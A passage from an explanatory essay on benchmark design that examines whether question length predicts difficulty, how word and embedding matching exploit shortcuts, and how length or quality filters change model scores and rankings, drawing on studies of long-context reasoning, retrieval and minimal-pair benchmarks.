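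A P value of 0.15 can't support that conclusion. If there were no trend, chance would still produce a result at least this strong about 15% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin 100 times and gets 58 heads has a similar P value, but hasn't shown that the coin is fair. The number of steps a model writes is also a doubtful measure of difficulty, because a model that overlooks a condition may write fewer steps on a harder problem. The paper is also inconsistent about such results. When it compares the lengths of right and wrong answers for a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, it reports a P value of 0.10 and says that "the problem remains".

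The rewriting experiment doesn't depend on this argument. It compares each rewritten problem with its original, so the number of steps stays the same as long as the rewrite is faithful.

### Filler with nothing in it

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) avoided the rewriting problem by leaving the wording alone. They split each item into the facts and the question and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The items came from GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and a set of short programming tasks. In a fourth task, the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them.

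To find out whether models fail on long inputs because they can't find the facts or for some other reason, researchers separately asked them to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU items exactly, but its accuracy on those same items was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

The filler in that test was essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the question 30,000 positions after the facts. Llama lost 20 to 50 points, depending on the task, and Mistral 7B, another small open model, lost 8 to 34. With 3,750 masked tokens, closer to WildBench's 3,000-token limit, the losses were 2 to 11 points.

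Models can lose accuracy on long inputs even when the facts are next to the question, so distance isn't the whole explanation either. When Du and colleagues put 30,000 tokens of blank space before the facts and kept the question beside them, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. They connect the drop to earlier work on how training biases models towards some positions in the input. If that is right, the drop has little to do with reading load as a person would experience it, since blank space gives a person nothing to read.

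The title's phrase "perfect retrieval" is a little too strong. A model that can recite the facts when asked may still fail to retrieve them properly while solving the problem. Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recitation alone, which would help whether or not retrieval is failing. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%.

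Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3 on programming, 1 on MMLU and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K and lost 4 or fewer on every other task. The paper's numbers for Claude are hard to trust because the rows for two different tasks are identical. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on any commercial model, partly because these models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The evidence that length lowers accuracy even when a model can find everything it needs therefore comes from two small open models.

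### When a long document makes a question harder

Qin, Barker and colleagues tested newer models in *Beyond Context Length* (October 2026). They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open Qwen models 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The questions came from 17 existing sources, including financial reports, novels and scientific papers. Neither commercial model is its maker's strongest, but both are much newer than the models in the other experiments.

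For each question, Qin and colleagues marked the evidence, meaning the passages that support the answer. They then measured three things besides length:

- Scope is the share of the document that is evidence, *S* / *L*, where *S* is the number of evidence tokens and *L* is the length of the document.
- Dispersion is how widely the evidence is scattered, (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*), where *H* is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last.
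- Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning that leads to the answer.

Suppose a 1,000-token document contains two 10-token pieces of evidence, so that *S* is 20 and the scope is 2%. If one piece is at the very start and the other at the very end, *H* is 1,000 and the dispersion is 980/980, or 1. If only 10 tokens separate them, *H* is 30 and the dispersion is 10/980, or about 0.01.

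Depth is the number of steps that must happen in sequence, so it doesn't always rise with the number of facts a question needs. "Which film was released first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*?" has a depth of 2 because the model can look up the two dates independently and then needs one more step to compare them. The same question about ten films would also have a depth of 2.

Qin and colleagues estimated how much the average score changes when one of these properties rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a task while the others stay fixed.

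| Property | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Document length | −1.66 |
| Scope | −2.14 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 |
| Depth | −1.60 |

All four effects are small. The figure for depth also averages in tasks where depth hardly varies, which count as zero. On the nine tasks where depth varies enough to measure, more depth lowered scores by 3.0 points and more length lowered them by 2.1.

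Length mattered more when the evidence was scattered. Moving from a shorter to a longer document lowered scores by 2.0 points when dispersion was high and by 1.1 when it was low. The drop was 1.6 points with broad evidence and 0.8 with narrow evidence. The paper's abstract describes this as a sharp decline in one case and relative stability in the other, which is strong wording for a difference of about one point. It is uncertain whether length also lowers scores more on questions that need deeper reasoning, because the estimated difference could easily be due to chance.

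In this collection, the correlation between document length and question depth was −0.01, so questions about longer documents didn't tend to need more steps. Limiting document length would remove a lot of reading and leave the amount of reasoning per question about the same. This is probably less true of mathematics problems, in which almost every sentence adds a condition.

Length was also a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. Knowing only a document's length reduced the prediction error by 0.6% compared with guessing the average score every time. Knowing only the question's source reduced it by 4.5%.

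The study compares different questions and doesn't vary the length of any one of them, so it can't show that length causes the failures. Gemini 3.7 Flash worked out the chains of reasoning, and when GPT-5.6 Terra did so independently, the two agreed on the depth of only 66% of the questions. Where a source didn't already mark the evidence, Qin and colleagues kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash could answer it three times in a row from the evidence alone. This removes questions whose reasoning is too hard for the model even without the surrounding document, so the study may understate the effect of depth.

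The models also differed on scope. Three did worse when a question had more evidence, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did better by 1.6 points. The marked evidence includes whole paragraphs and tables around each relevant passage, so more evidence could give a model more helpful context as well as more facts to combine.

### Steps that a question doesn't need

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest counterexample to the idea that longer questions are harder. It tests models on questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Every question comes with a small program that produces the answer. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" the program finds the cylinder, finds the objects behind it, keeps the cube and reads off its colour. The size of a question is the number of operations in its program.

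Johnson and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as question size increased, since a question with a bigger program requires more reasoning. On questions that asked for an attribute of an object, they found that "accuracy appears unrelated to question size". On one group of these questions, some models did better as the questions got bigger.

The reason is that many of the operations were unnecessary. If both cubes in the picture are brown, a model can answer a question about the color of the cube behind the cylinder without finding the cylinder. Johnson and colleagues therefore removed operations from each program as long as the answer stayed the same, and called the number of remaining operations the effective size. Every model made more errors as effective size increased.

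CLEVR measures a question's size in operations, not words, so the result is as much about steps as about length. A question is harder when it has more steps that a model can't avoid, and that number depends on the picture as well as the question. For example, finding the colour of the cube behind the cylinder takes more steps if one cube is brown and the other is grey than if both are the same colour, but the question has the same number of words in either case.

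The models in this test were primitive by current standards. None did better than chance on questions about whether two objects were the same size or colour. But the distinction between the steps a question mentions and the steps it requires doesn't depend on the model. It also applies to a contract question that cites five clauses when any one of them would be enough to answer it.

Language models also seem to treat long questions as hard. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) had two models write 378 multiple-choice questions for data science courses and label each one easy, medium or hard. The questions labelled harder were longer and had longer answer options. Students then answered 311 of the questions in class, and the correlation between the labels and actual difficulty was 0.06.

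Questions with longer answer options were slightly easier for the students, with a correlation of −0.18. Detailed options may make it clearer what the question is asking, or students may be able to spot a correct option by its length. The evidence is limited because about 70% of the questions drew no wrong answers, which leaves little variation in difficulty to predict, and because students and models may find different things hard.

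The result still gives benchmark builders reason to be cautious about using language models to rate difficulty. If the ratings WildBench used to remove easy tasks partly reflect length, that step removed more short tasks after the ten-token minimum had already excluded some.

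## How question length affects semantic matching

Extra words can make a question harder to reason through, but they also give a model more to match, which can make the question easier to answer without reasoning. The added words can help the model if they also appear near the right answer, or mislead it if they appear near a wrong one.

### How matching picks an answer

A program that answers by matching works like this:

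1. It turns the question into something it can compare. This may be the set of words in the question, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It does the same for each candidate. The candidates may be the sentences of a passage, the documents in a collection or the options in a multiple-choice question.
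3. It scores how close each candidate is to the question and picks the closest.

None of these steps checks whether the candidate answers the question.

For sets of words, the simplest score is lexical overlap. If *Q* is the set of words in the question and *D* is the set of words in the candidate, the overlap is

*C*(*Q*, *D*) = |*Q* ∩ *D*| / |*Q*|

or the share of the question's words that the candidate also contains. Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, use this version in a study of searching Arabic poetry. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* divides by the number of words in the answer option instead, so a long option doesn't win just by containing more words.

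For embeddings, the usual score is cosine similarity. If the question's embedding is *q* and the candidate's is *d*, it is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … ) / (√(*q*₁² + *q*₂² + …) × √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …))

The score is 1 if the two lists are the same apart from scale, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Cosine similarity also works on sets of words. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the formula reduces to |*Q* ∩ *D*| / √(|*Q*| × |*D*|).

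Search programs called retrievers follow these steps literally. A dense retriever compares embeddings, while BM25, an older method, scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. A language model answering a question may behave as if it ran a matching program, though it has no separate one. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* found that two small language models learned to use lexical overlap very early in training on multiple-choice questions, and suggests that attention, the mechanism that relates each word of the input to the others, may let models detect repeated words from the start.

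Matching can find many of the needed documents even when questions are meant to require more than matching. In *StratRAG*, Patodiya (2026) used 200 questions that each need facts from two documents, and mixed those two with 13 others. Picking two documents at random would find about 13% of the right ones. BM25's top two included 60% of them, and a dense retriever's top two included 65%. These figures measure only how well matching finds the documents, and a model would still have to combine them to answer the questions.

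### One question at three lengths

Suppose a passage about a town contains these two sentences:

Inspectors found cracks in the piers, and the council shut the bridge in 1987. It repainted the bridge and its railings in 1994.

The table gives five ways to ask when the bridge closed. The first sentence contains the right answer and the second contains a wrong one. The scores ignore function words such as "the", "what" and "did", which leaves eight words in the first sentence and five in the second.

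| Question | Words | Overlap, right | Overlap, wrong | Cosine, right | Cosine, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge close? | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| In what year did the council shut the bridge over the river? | 12 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| In what year did the council stop cars from using the bridge? | 12 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Inspectors found cracks in the piers, so the council had to shut the bridge to cars and trucks. In what year did it do so? | 25 | 7/10 | 2/10 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
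| I know that the council repainted the bridge and its railings, but in what year did it stop cars from driving over to the market? | 25 | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The 5-word question shares only the word "bridge" with each sentence, so the sentences tie on overlap. Cosine similarity ranks the wrong sentence higher because it divides by the size of the candidate sentence, and the wrong one is shorter.

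In the first 12-word question, the word "shut" is enough to make both scores higher for the right sentence. The other 12-word question uses "stop cars from using" instead, and overlap is tied again while cosine similarity is higher for the wrong sentence.

The 25-word questions differ even more. Seven of the ten counted words in the question about the inspectors come from the right sentence, which nearly reveals the answer. In the question that mentions repainting, four of the ten come from the wrong sentence. A person would understand that the repainting is only background, but a program that counts words wouldn't.

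A good embedding would do better than these word counts on the 5-word question, since it would probably place "close" near "shut". So the question is easier to answer by matching, even though word overlap suggests there is no shortcut.

### When only one answer fits

If the passage didn't mention the repainting, 1987 would be the only year in it, and a model could answer all five questions by looking for a year. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* calls this shortcut "type matching". It works when the question indicates what kind of thing the answer is, such as a person or a date, and the passage contains only one thing of that kind.

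Type matching may be a problem with longer questions as well as very short ones, which say little beyond the type of answer wanted. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested how much of a question a model needs by giving it only the first few words. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, their model had an F1 score of 77.2 out of 100 with the full questions. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The model scored 44.6 with the first four words of each question, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. With just two words, such as "When did", it still scored at least 50 on 22.4% of the questions.

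But those questions originally averaged almost 12 tokens, and for about a fifth of them the model could do without most of the question. The shortcut came from the passage, so a minimum question length would have kept most of these questions.

*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) separates the two more cleanly by pairing each question with two versions of the same passage, one of them without the sentences that contain other possible answers of the right type. For the question "When did Luther graduate?", the full passage gives 1501, when Luther entered university, and 1506, when he received his master's degree, while the shortened passage gives only 1506. The question has four words in both cases, so filtering by question length could not separate the easy version from the hard one.

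BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned the easy versions faster, reaching an F1 score of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the hard versions. BiDAF, an older model, scored 69 on hard test questions after training on hard questions alone, but only 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores matter less than the experimental design.

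### Word matching depends on who wrote the question

To measure word matching, Sugawara and colleagues checked whether the right answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. This was true for 76.3% of SQuAD questions, and the model scored 80.6 on those and 66.4 on the rest. A SQuAD passage has only about five sentences, so picking a sentence at random would find the answer fairly often.

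Four of their other benchmarks have passages of about 30 sentences, which makes them easier to compare with one another.

| Benchmark | Average question length (tokens) | Sentences per passage | Answer in the most similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 6.1 | 31.5 | 18.6% |
| NewsQA | 8.0 | 30.3 | 46.3% |
| NarrativeQA | 9.9 | 27.6 | 52.6% |
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 28.5 | 20.5% |

TriviaQA has the longest questions but close to the lowest share, probably because its questions come from quizzes, whose writers hadn't seen the passages. MS MARCO's questions come from search engine users, who hadn't seen them either. NarrativeQA's question writers had the text in front of them, and NewsQA's had the headline, so they could borrow the wording. The benchmarks also differ in subject and in how people wrote the answers, so four averages can't prove this explanation, but they suggest that question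 length is a poor guide to how much a question gives away.

Models do not always do better on questions whose answer is in the sentence most similar to the question. On three of the multiple-choice benchmarks that Sugawara and colleagues tested, their model did slightly worse on these questions than on the rest.

Questions of the same length can also differ in how much they overlap with their passages. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) compares SQuAD with OneStop, another set of reading questions. The questions average ten words in both, and the passages are about equally long, but the overlap between question and passage is 53% in SQuAD and 46% in OneStop. Within OneStop, questions have a 33% overlap with the part of the passage that contains the answer and 28% with the rest. A word-matching program relies on this five-point difference to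 choose the right part, so a question can share many words with a passage and still be hard to answer by matching.

### When the gap in length is the clue

In some tasks a model can use length directly, without comparing any words. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, studied tasks in which a model decides whether two texts match, for example whether two questions on the website Quora ask the same thing. They measured the gap in length as

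|*L*₁ − *L*₂| / min(*L*₁, *L*₂)

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the numbers of words in the two texts. A 10-word text and a 22-word text have a gap of 12/10, or 1.2.

Jiang and colleagues sorted the Quora pairs by the difference in length between the two questions and split them into four groups. From the smallest differences to the largest, the share of pairs that were matches was 41%, 45%, 38% and 24%. A model could therefore gain some accuracy by answering "no match" whenever the lengths were very different. The same general pattern appeared in the three other datasets they examined.

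To test whether models used the clue, Jiang and colleagues removed pairs until every group of Quora pairs had the same share of matches, 37%. Four models then lost between 0.6 and 1.5 points of accuracy. Across all four datasets, they count a drop in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In two of those 14, one measure of performance fell while the other rose, so the count is a little high.

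Two questions of very different lengths often do ask different things, so many of the removed pairs were probably easy to judge by meaning alone, and losing them may account for part of the drop. Better evidence that length affects matching comes from the balanced set, where the models recognised fewer of the true matches as the gap in length grew.

A length filter would do little about this. If both texts must have between *a* and *b* words, the largest possible gap is (*b* − *a*)/*a*. Limits of 10 and 20 words would keep the gap at 1 or below, but limits of 10 and 3,000 would allow a gap of 299. A filter that applies only to the question does not change the length of the other text.

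### Long texts and blurred embeddings

Document length also affects the scores that dense retrievers give. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used 250 queries written from templates, such as "What series is Lost Verizon part of?", to compare pairs of documents that differed in only one respect. In one test, the first document was a single sentence containing the answer and the second was the same sentence followed by more text. The retrievers consistently scored the single sentence higher. They also gave higher scores to documents that put the relevant sentence first, repeated the name from the query or spelled it the same way.

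Fayyaz and colleagues report these preferences mainly as t-statistics, which show how consistent a difference is across the 250 pairs but not how much it would matter in a real search.

They then combined several biases in one test. In each pair, one document repeated the name from the query and added a sentence that mentioned it but didn't give the answer. The other had the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The best of eight models preferred the document with the answer in 8.0% of pairs, and the worst in 0.4%. Few real documents look like either of these. The test also changed length, position and repetition together, so it can't isolate the effect of length.

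A document can also score higher because it is long. Zouak and colleagues split each poem into parts and scored the poem by its best-matching part. A long poem has more parts, so it has more chances to match. Partly for this reason, they left out every poem of more than 16 verses, which removed about a third of one of their two collections.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that mixed content does more to blur a long text's embedding than length does. Suppose the embedding of a text is the average of the embeddings of its *k* sentences. If *c* is the average value of 1 minus the cosine similarity between two of its sentences, then the average similarity between a sentence and the whole text is

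√(1 − *c*(*k* − 1)/*k*)

Suppose a text's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, and *c* is the cosine distance between any two of those sentences. For ten closely related sentences (*c* = 0.2), the text's cosine similarity to each sentence is 0.91, and for a hundred it is still 0.90. For ten sentences on different subjects (*c* = 0.8), it is only 0.53. Real models don't simply average sentences, but when Gao and colleagues tested one on groups of ten sentences, groups with more varied content tended to have embeddings further from those of their individual sentences (rank correlation 0.88).

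Long questions probably have the same problem when they cover several topics. If a tenant describes a broken boiler, a noisy neighbour and a rent increase, then asks how to get a deposit back, the embedding of the whole message may be closer to advice about boilers than to advice about deposits. A message of the same length that was entirely about the deposit wouldn't have this problem.

Length can also shift similarity scores when the subject stays the same. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and measured the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. From 10 to 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with one embedding model and from 0.452 to 0.612 with another, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with a third.

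With the first two models, a benchmark builder who looks for shortcuts by flagging every question whose similarity to its answer passage exceeds a fixed value might flag long texts just for being long. It is safer to check whether the right passage scores higher than wrong passages of similar length for the same question.

### Searching for half-remembered poems

The best evidence on word overlap and query length together comes from Zouak and colleagues' study of classical Arabic poetry, published in October 2026. They tested BM25 and nine dense retrievers on 502 queries, each written to find one particular poem. For 244 queries, the writers imagined someone who half-remembers the poem, so they could use some of its wording. For the other 258, they described poems from a different collection in abstract terms. The abstract queries were longer, averaging 12.8 tokens compared with 10.5, but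 shared only 15% of their words with the poem, compared with 37% for the first group.

The study counts a query as quoting the poem if the two share at least three consecutive words. The table shows how often BM25 and the strongest dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, ranked the right poem in their top five results.

| Queries | Number | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-remembered, quoting | 80 | 100% | 86.3% |
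| Half-remembered, not quoting | 164 | 62.2% | 64.6% |
| All half-remembered | 244 | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Abstract | 258 | 39.2% | 74.8% |

Queries that quote a poem may also be easier for other reasons, so Zouak and colleagues added half a verse of the poem to each non-quoting query. BM25 then found every poem, a gain of 37.8 points. Qwen gained between 12.8 and 23.2 points, depending on which half-verse they added. These edits lengthened the queries as well as increasing their overlap with the poems.

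In the more useful edit, one of the researchers rewrote the quoted words in 79 queries without changing what each query asked for. The average length barely changed, from 10.9 to 11.3 tokens, but BM25's success rate fell from 100% to 64.6% and Qwen's from 86.1% to 67.1%. In a statistical model of all 502 queries, controlling for query length and several other properties hardly changed the estimated effect of overlap for any of the ten systems.

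The edits also explain why BM25 ranked first on the half-remembered queries. If a share *p* of the queries quote the poem, the figures in the table give these success rates, in per cent:

BM25: 62.2 + 37.8*p*
Qwen: 64.6 + 21.7*p*

Qwen and BM25 perform equally when *p*, the share of quoting queries, is about 0.15. Qwen leads below that value and BM25 leads above it. In this set *p* was 0.33. The crossing point is uncertain because the difference on non-quoting queries is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, so nobody knows what *p* would be for real readers.

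Someone who remembers half a line and wants the rest of the poem needs a system that matches words. Word matching would be a shortcut if the benchmark claimed to measure whether a system understands what poems are about. Zouak and colleagues tested that understanding separately with 200 queries that named only a theme, such as "pride and valour", and had a language model judge the results. BM25 came last of the ten systems on both collections.

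Technical questions show a similar effect. The queries in *BRIGHT* (2024), a benchmark for searches that require reasoning, average 194 tokens, yet the retrievers available at the time did poorly on them. They did much better when they searched with a language model's reasoning about the query instead of the query itself. With GPT-4's reasoning, BM25 did best of all. BM25 only matches words, so the reasoning must have contained words from the right documents that the original queries lacked.

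*ReasonIR* (2025) found that retrievers also improved on the same benchmark when rewritten queries grew from 64 to 256 tokens. The longer queries helped because a language model had already done some of the reasoning and added its conclusions. Adding 200 words about an unrelated problem is unlikely to bring the same benefit.

### What a two-sided filter would remove

A question is open to word matching when it shares more with the right candidate than with the wrong ones. Its length is an imperfect sign of that, as the five questions about the bridge show. Suppose a builder keeps only questions of 8 to 20 words, hoping to remove shortcuts:

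- The filter catches the 25-word question about the inspectors, which gives the answer away.
- It misses the 12-word question with "shut" in it, which a program can also answer by matching.
- It wrongly removes "When did the bridge close?" and the question that mentions repainting. Word matching fails on both, so they are among the better tests of understanding.

A program that picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity gets two of the five questions right (40%) before trimming and one of the remaining two (50%) after. Although the filter removed a shortcut, it made the set slightly easier for a program that only matches words.

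Five invented questions can't show how often this happens. An upper limit on length could remove many shortcuts if most of the long questions in a pool quote their sources, but it would mainly remove questions that are hard to match if most are long because users describe their circumstances.

A builder can find out which is true by running a simple word-matching program, such as BM25, on the pool before choosing length limits. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) runs BM25 on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, and finds that it ranks a correct passage first for only 22.7% of the questions. A builder can split such results by length. If BM25 succeeds about as often on the longest and shortest questions as on the rest, trimming them won't make the benchmark less open to word matching.

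## How trimming changes scores and rankings

A length filter raises a model's score if the model does worse on the removed items than on the rest, and lowers it if the model does better on them. Finding out which has happened requires testing the model on the removed items.

### What trimming does to one score

Suppose a filter removes a share *w* of the item pool. A model's accuracy is *K* on the items the filter keeps and *R* on the items it removes. The model's score on the full pool is the weighted average

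*F* = (1 − *w*)*K* + *wR*

The trimmed benchmark reports *K*, so trimming changes the score by

*K* − *F* = *w*(*K* − *R*)

If the filter removes 20% of the items, and a model gets 80% of the kept items right but 65% of the removed ones, trimming raises its score by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. If the model instead gets 95% of the removed items right, trimming lowers its score by 3 points.

Even when *R*, the accuracy on the removed items, is unknown, it must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much the score can change. The section-length limit in AgentHop removed 2.6% of the items. For a model with 80% accuracy on the remaining items, removing them could have raised the score by at most 2.1 points or lowered it by at most 0.5. A filter that removes 20% of the items could raise the same model's score by up to 16 points or lower it by up to 4.

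Trimming by length can affect scores differently even within one benchmark. *SAKE* (2026), a set of questions on software architecture, reports accuracy by prompt length. Over the whole set, every model did worst on the shortest prompts (under 135 words), so removing them would raise every score. In the hardest subject area, accuracy fell as prompts got longer, so scores there would rise if the longest prompts were removed.

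### A quality filter that raised scores

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured how much one filter raised scores. The filter selected items by a language model's judgment instead of by length, but the identity holds for any rule that removes items.

The benchmarks consist of minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a verb ending or a word choice. One sentence is meant to be acceptable and the other not, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. Tang and Qu used 348 pairs in English and 1,693 in Quebec French. Between 12 and 21 people had already judged each pair, so Tang and Qu could check whether the filter removed bad items or good ones.

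Gemini 3.8 Flash rated every sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other sentence in its pair. The filter flagged a pair unless the acceptable sentence got the higher rating. Tang and Qu then tested ten small open models with and without the flagged pairs. Removing those pairs raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

Many of the pairs that the filter removed were sound. Of the 426 French pairs it flagged, only 85 lacked majority support from the human judges. In one of the others, 92% of the judges preferred "copinages" to the English borrowing "plugs", but only two of the ten models did.

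The models did poorly on the removed pairs. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the ten models, rose from 87.9% to 94.4% on the French set when the filter removed a quarter of it. Because the full-set score is a weighted average of the scores on the kept and removed pairs, the model must have been right on only about 69% of the removed pairs.

Part of the effect may be that debatable pairs are hard for models no matter who flags them. Among pairs that most people accepted, models scored 18.9 points lower on those the Gemini filter flagged than on the rest. In a separate check, the gap was 13.7 points for pairs that one human judge flagged and 21.7 points for pairs that a majority of three judges flagged. But in that check the Gemini filter flagged 19.4% of the sound pairs, while the three judges flagged only 5.9%. Since the change in score is *w* times the difference in accuracy, a filter that removes three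 times as many hard, sound pairs will inflate scores about three times as much.

The size of the effect also varied between languages. In a repeat of the experiment on Dutch pairs, with the procedure fixed in advance, the filter raised accuracy by only 1.6 points more than random removal, mainly because it flagged fewer pairs. Tang and Qu suspect that the rating model and the tested models share preferences because they were trained on similar text, though the experiment doesn't test this.

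A length filter removes questions only for their length, but it would still inflate models' scores if many of the shortest and longest questions were sound ones that people can answer and models can't.

Filters that use models' answers can also lower scores. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, excludes questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows that a rule like this penalises the models on the panel. When one model's answer decides whether a question stays, the question stays only if that model got it wrong. In simulations with panels of eight on a programming benchmark, a model scored about 4 points lower when it was on the panel than when an outside model took its place. Length filters avoid this problem because they don't use models' answers.

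In Tang and Qu's experiment, the filter inflated most of the scores by similar amounts, so at most 2 of the 45 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking.

### When two models change places

Trimming changes a ranking when it affects the models differently. In this invented example, model A does poorly on the shortest and longest questions, while model B does about equally well at every length.

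| Items | Share of pool | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Long | 10% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Full pool | 100% | 0.770 | 0.787 |
| After trimming both tails | 80% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On the full pool, B leads A by 1.7 points. Trimming raises A's score by 3 points and B's by only 0.3, which puts A ahead by 1 point.

Li gives a general condition for such a reversal. If A leads by *D* on the kept items, then B leads on the full pool exactly when its lead on the removed items is larger than

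*D*(1 − *w*) / *w*

To be ahead on the full benchmark, B needs to lead by more than 1 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 points on the removed items. B averages 0.775 on them and A averages 0.65, so B leads by 12.5 points and is ahead overall. If the filter had removed only 2% of the items, B would have needed a lead of more than 49 points on them. If A had also led by 5 points on the remaining items, no result on the removed items could have put B ahead.

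A reader of the trimmed benchmark also shouldn't make much of A's lead. If the pool has 1,000 items, 800 remain after trimming. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 800 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 800) ≈ 0.020

or 2 points, twice A's lead. Because both models answer the same items, a paired comparison would be more precise. Even so, a one-point lead would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 2% of the items. B's lead on the full pool is uncertain too, since it is slightly smaller than its own standard error of 1.9 points.

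The models differ most clearly on the 100 short items, where B leads by 20 points with a standard error of about 6. This is strong evidence that B handles short questions better. A builder who trims the pool discards this evidence and publishes a one-point lead that may be due to chance.

### What happens to real rankings

No published study appears to have ranked the same models on one benchmark with and without a length filter, so the effect on rankings has to be inferred from the effects of other filters and from results split by length.

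Li studied three programming benchmarks whose builders selected the questions from larger benchmarks. For every pair of AI systems, Li checked whether the same one led on both the smaller and larger versions. The last column of the table shows how many pairs usually change order in a random subset of the same size.

| Smaller benchmark | Items kept | Basis for selection | Pairs that changed order | Random subsets |
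|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 of 2,294 | Limits on scope | 4 of 276 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 1,699 | Human review | 2 of 276 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 of 1,140 | Difficulty for models | 935 of 11,628 | 615–975 |

None of the three selections changed the rankings more than random removal would. SWE-bench Lite is the closest to a test of trimming, because it requires problem descriptions of at least 40 words. But it also excludes descriptions with images and problems whose solution changes more than one file, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

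On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, 261 of 2,775 pairs of models changed order, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets. Most of these changes involved weak models. The kept questions were so hard that 31 models scored between 24% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their order was mostly luck. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets. A length filter could have a similar effect if it left only questions that most models fail, or only ones that most get right.

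Li found one reversal in ranking caused by a rule that, like a length limit, doesn't depend on any model's answers. WN18RR tests programs that fill in missing links between word meanings in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. It includes only 41,105 of the 112,199 meanings that its builders could have used, so the programs have fewer wrong answers to rule out. Li put the missing meanings back as possible answers and compared 15 pairs of programs. The score was the average share of wrong answers that a program ranked below the right one. DistMult led ConvE by 0.006 on the original benchmark, but ConvE led by 0.010 with the missing meanings included.

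That reversal disappeared when Li gave rare meanings less weight, and it didn't occur on a measure based on how high the right answer ranks. WN18RR's rule also removes possible answers within each question, rather than whole questions as a length filter does.

Trimming is most likely to change the order of models with close scores. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) rebuilt five benchmarks from items that don't favour one model family over another of equal ability. Overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of the five benchmarks, nearly tied models swapped places more often than they did on comparable random subsets. Leaderboards often separate models by less than a point, so the choice of items can determine which model ranks first.

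Results split by length are mixed. In the hardest area of *SAKE*, Grok 4.1 Fast led on the shortest prompts, Grok 4.2 led on prompts of 135 to 265 words, and four models tied for first on longer ones. This resembles the invented example, but the four-way tie suggests that there were few questions at each length.

In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, none of the 11 models scored significantly differently on conversations of up to six turns than on longer ones, and the ranking held for both. Only 38 of the 200 conversations were longer than six turns, and none had more than 11, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect and gives no information about very long conversations.

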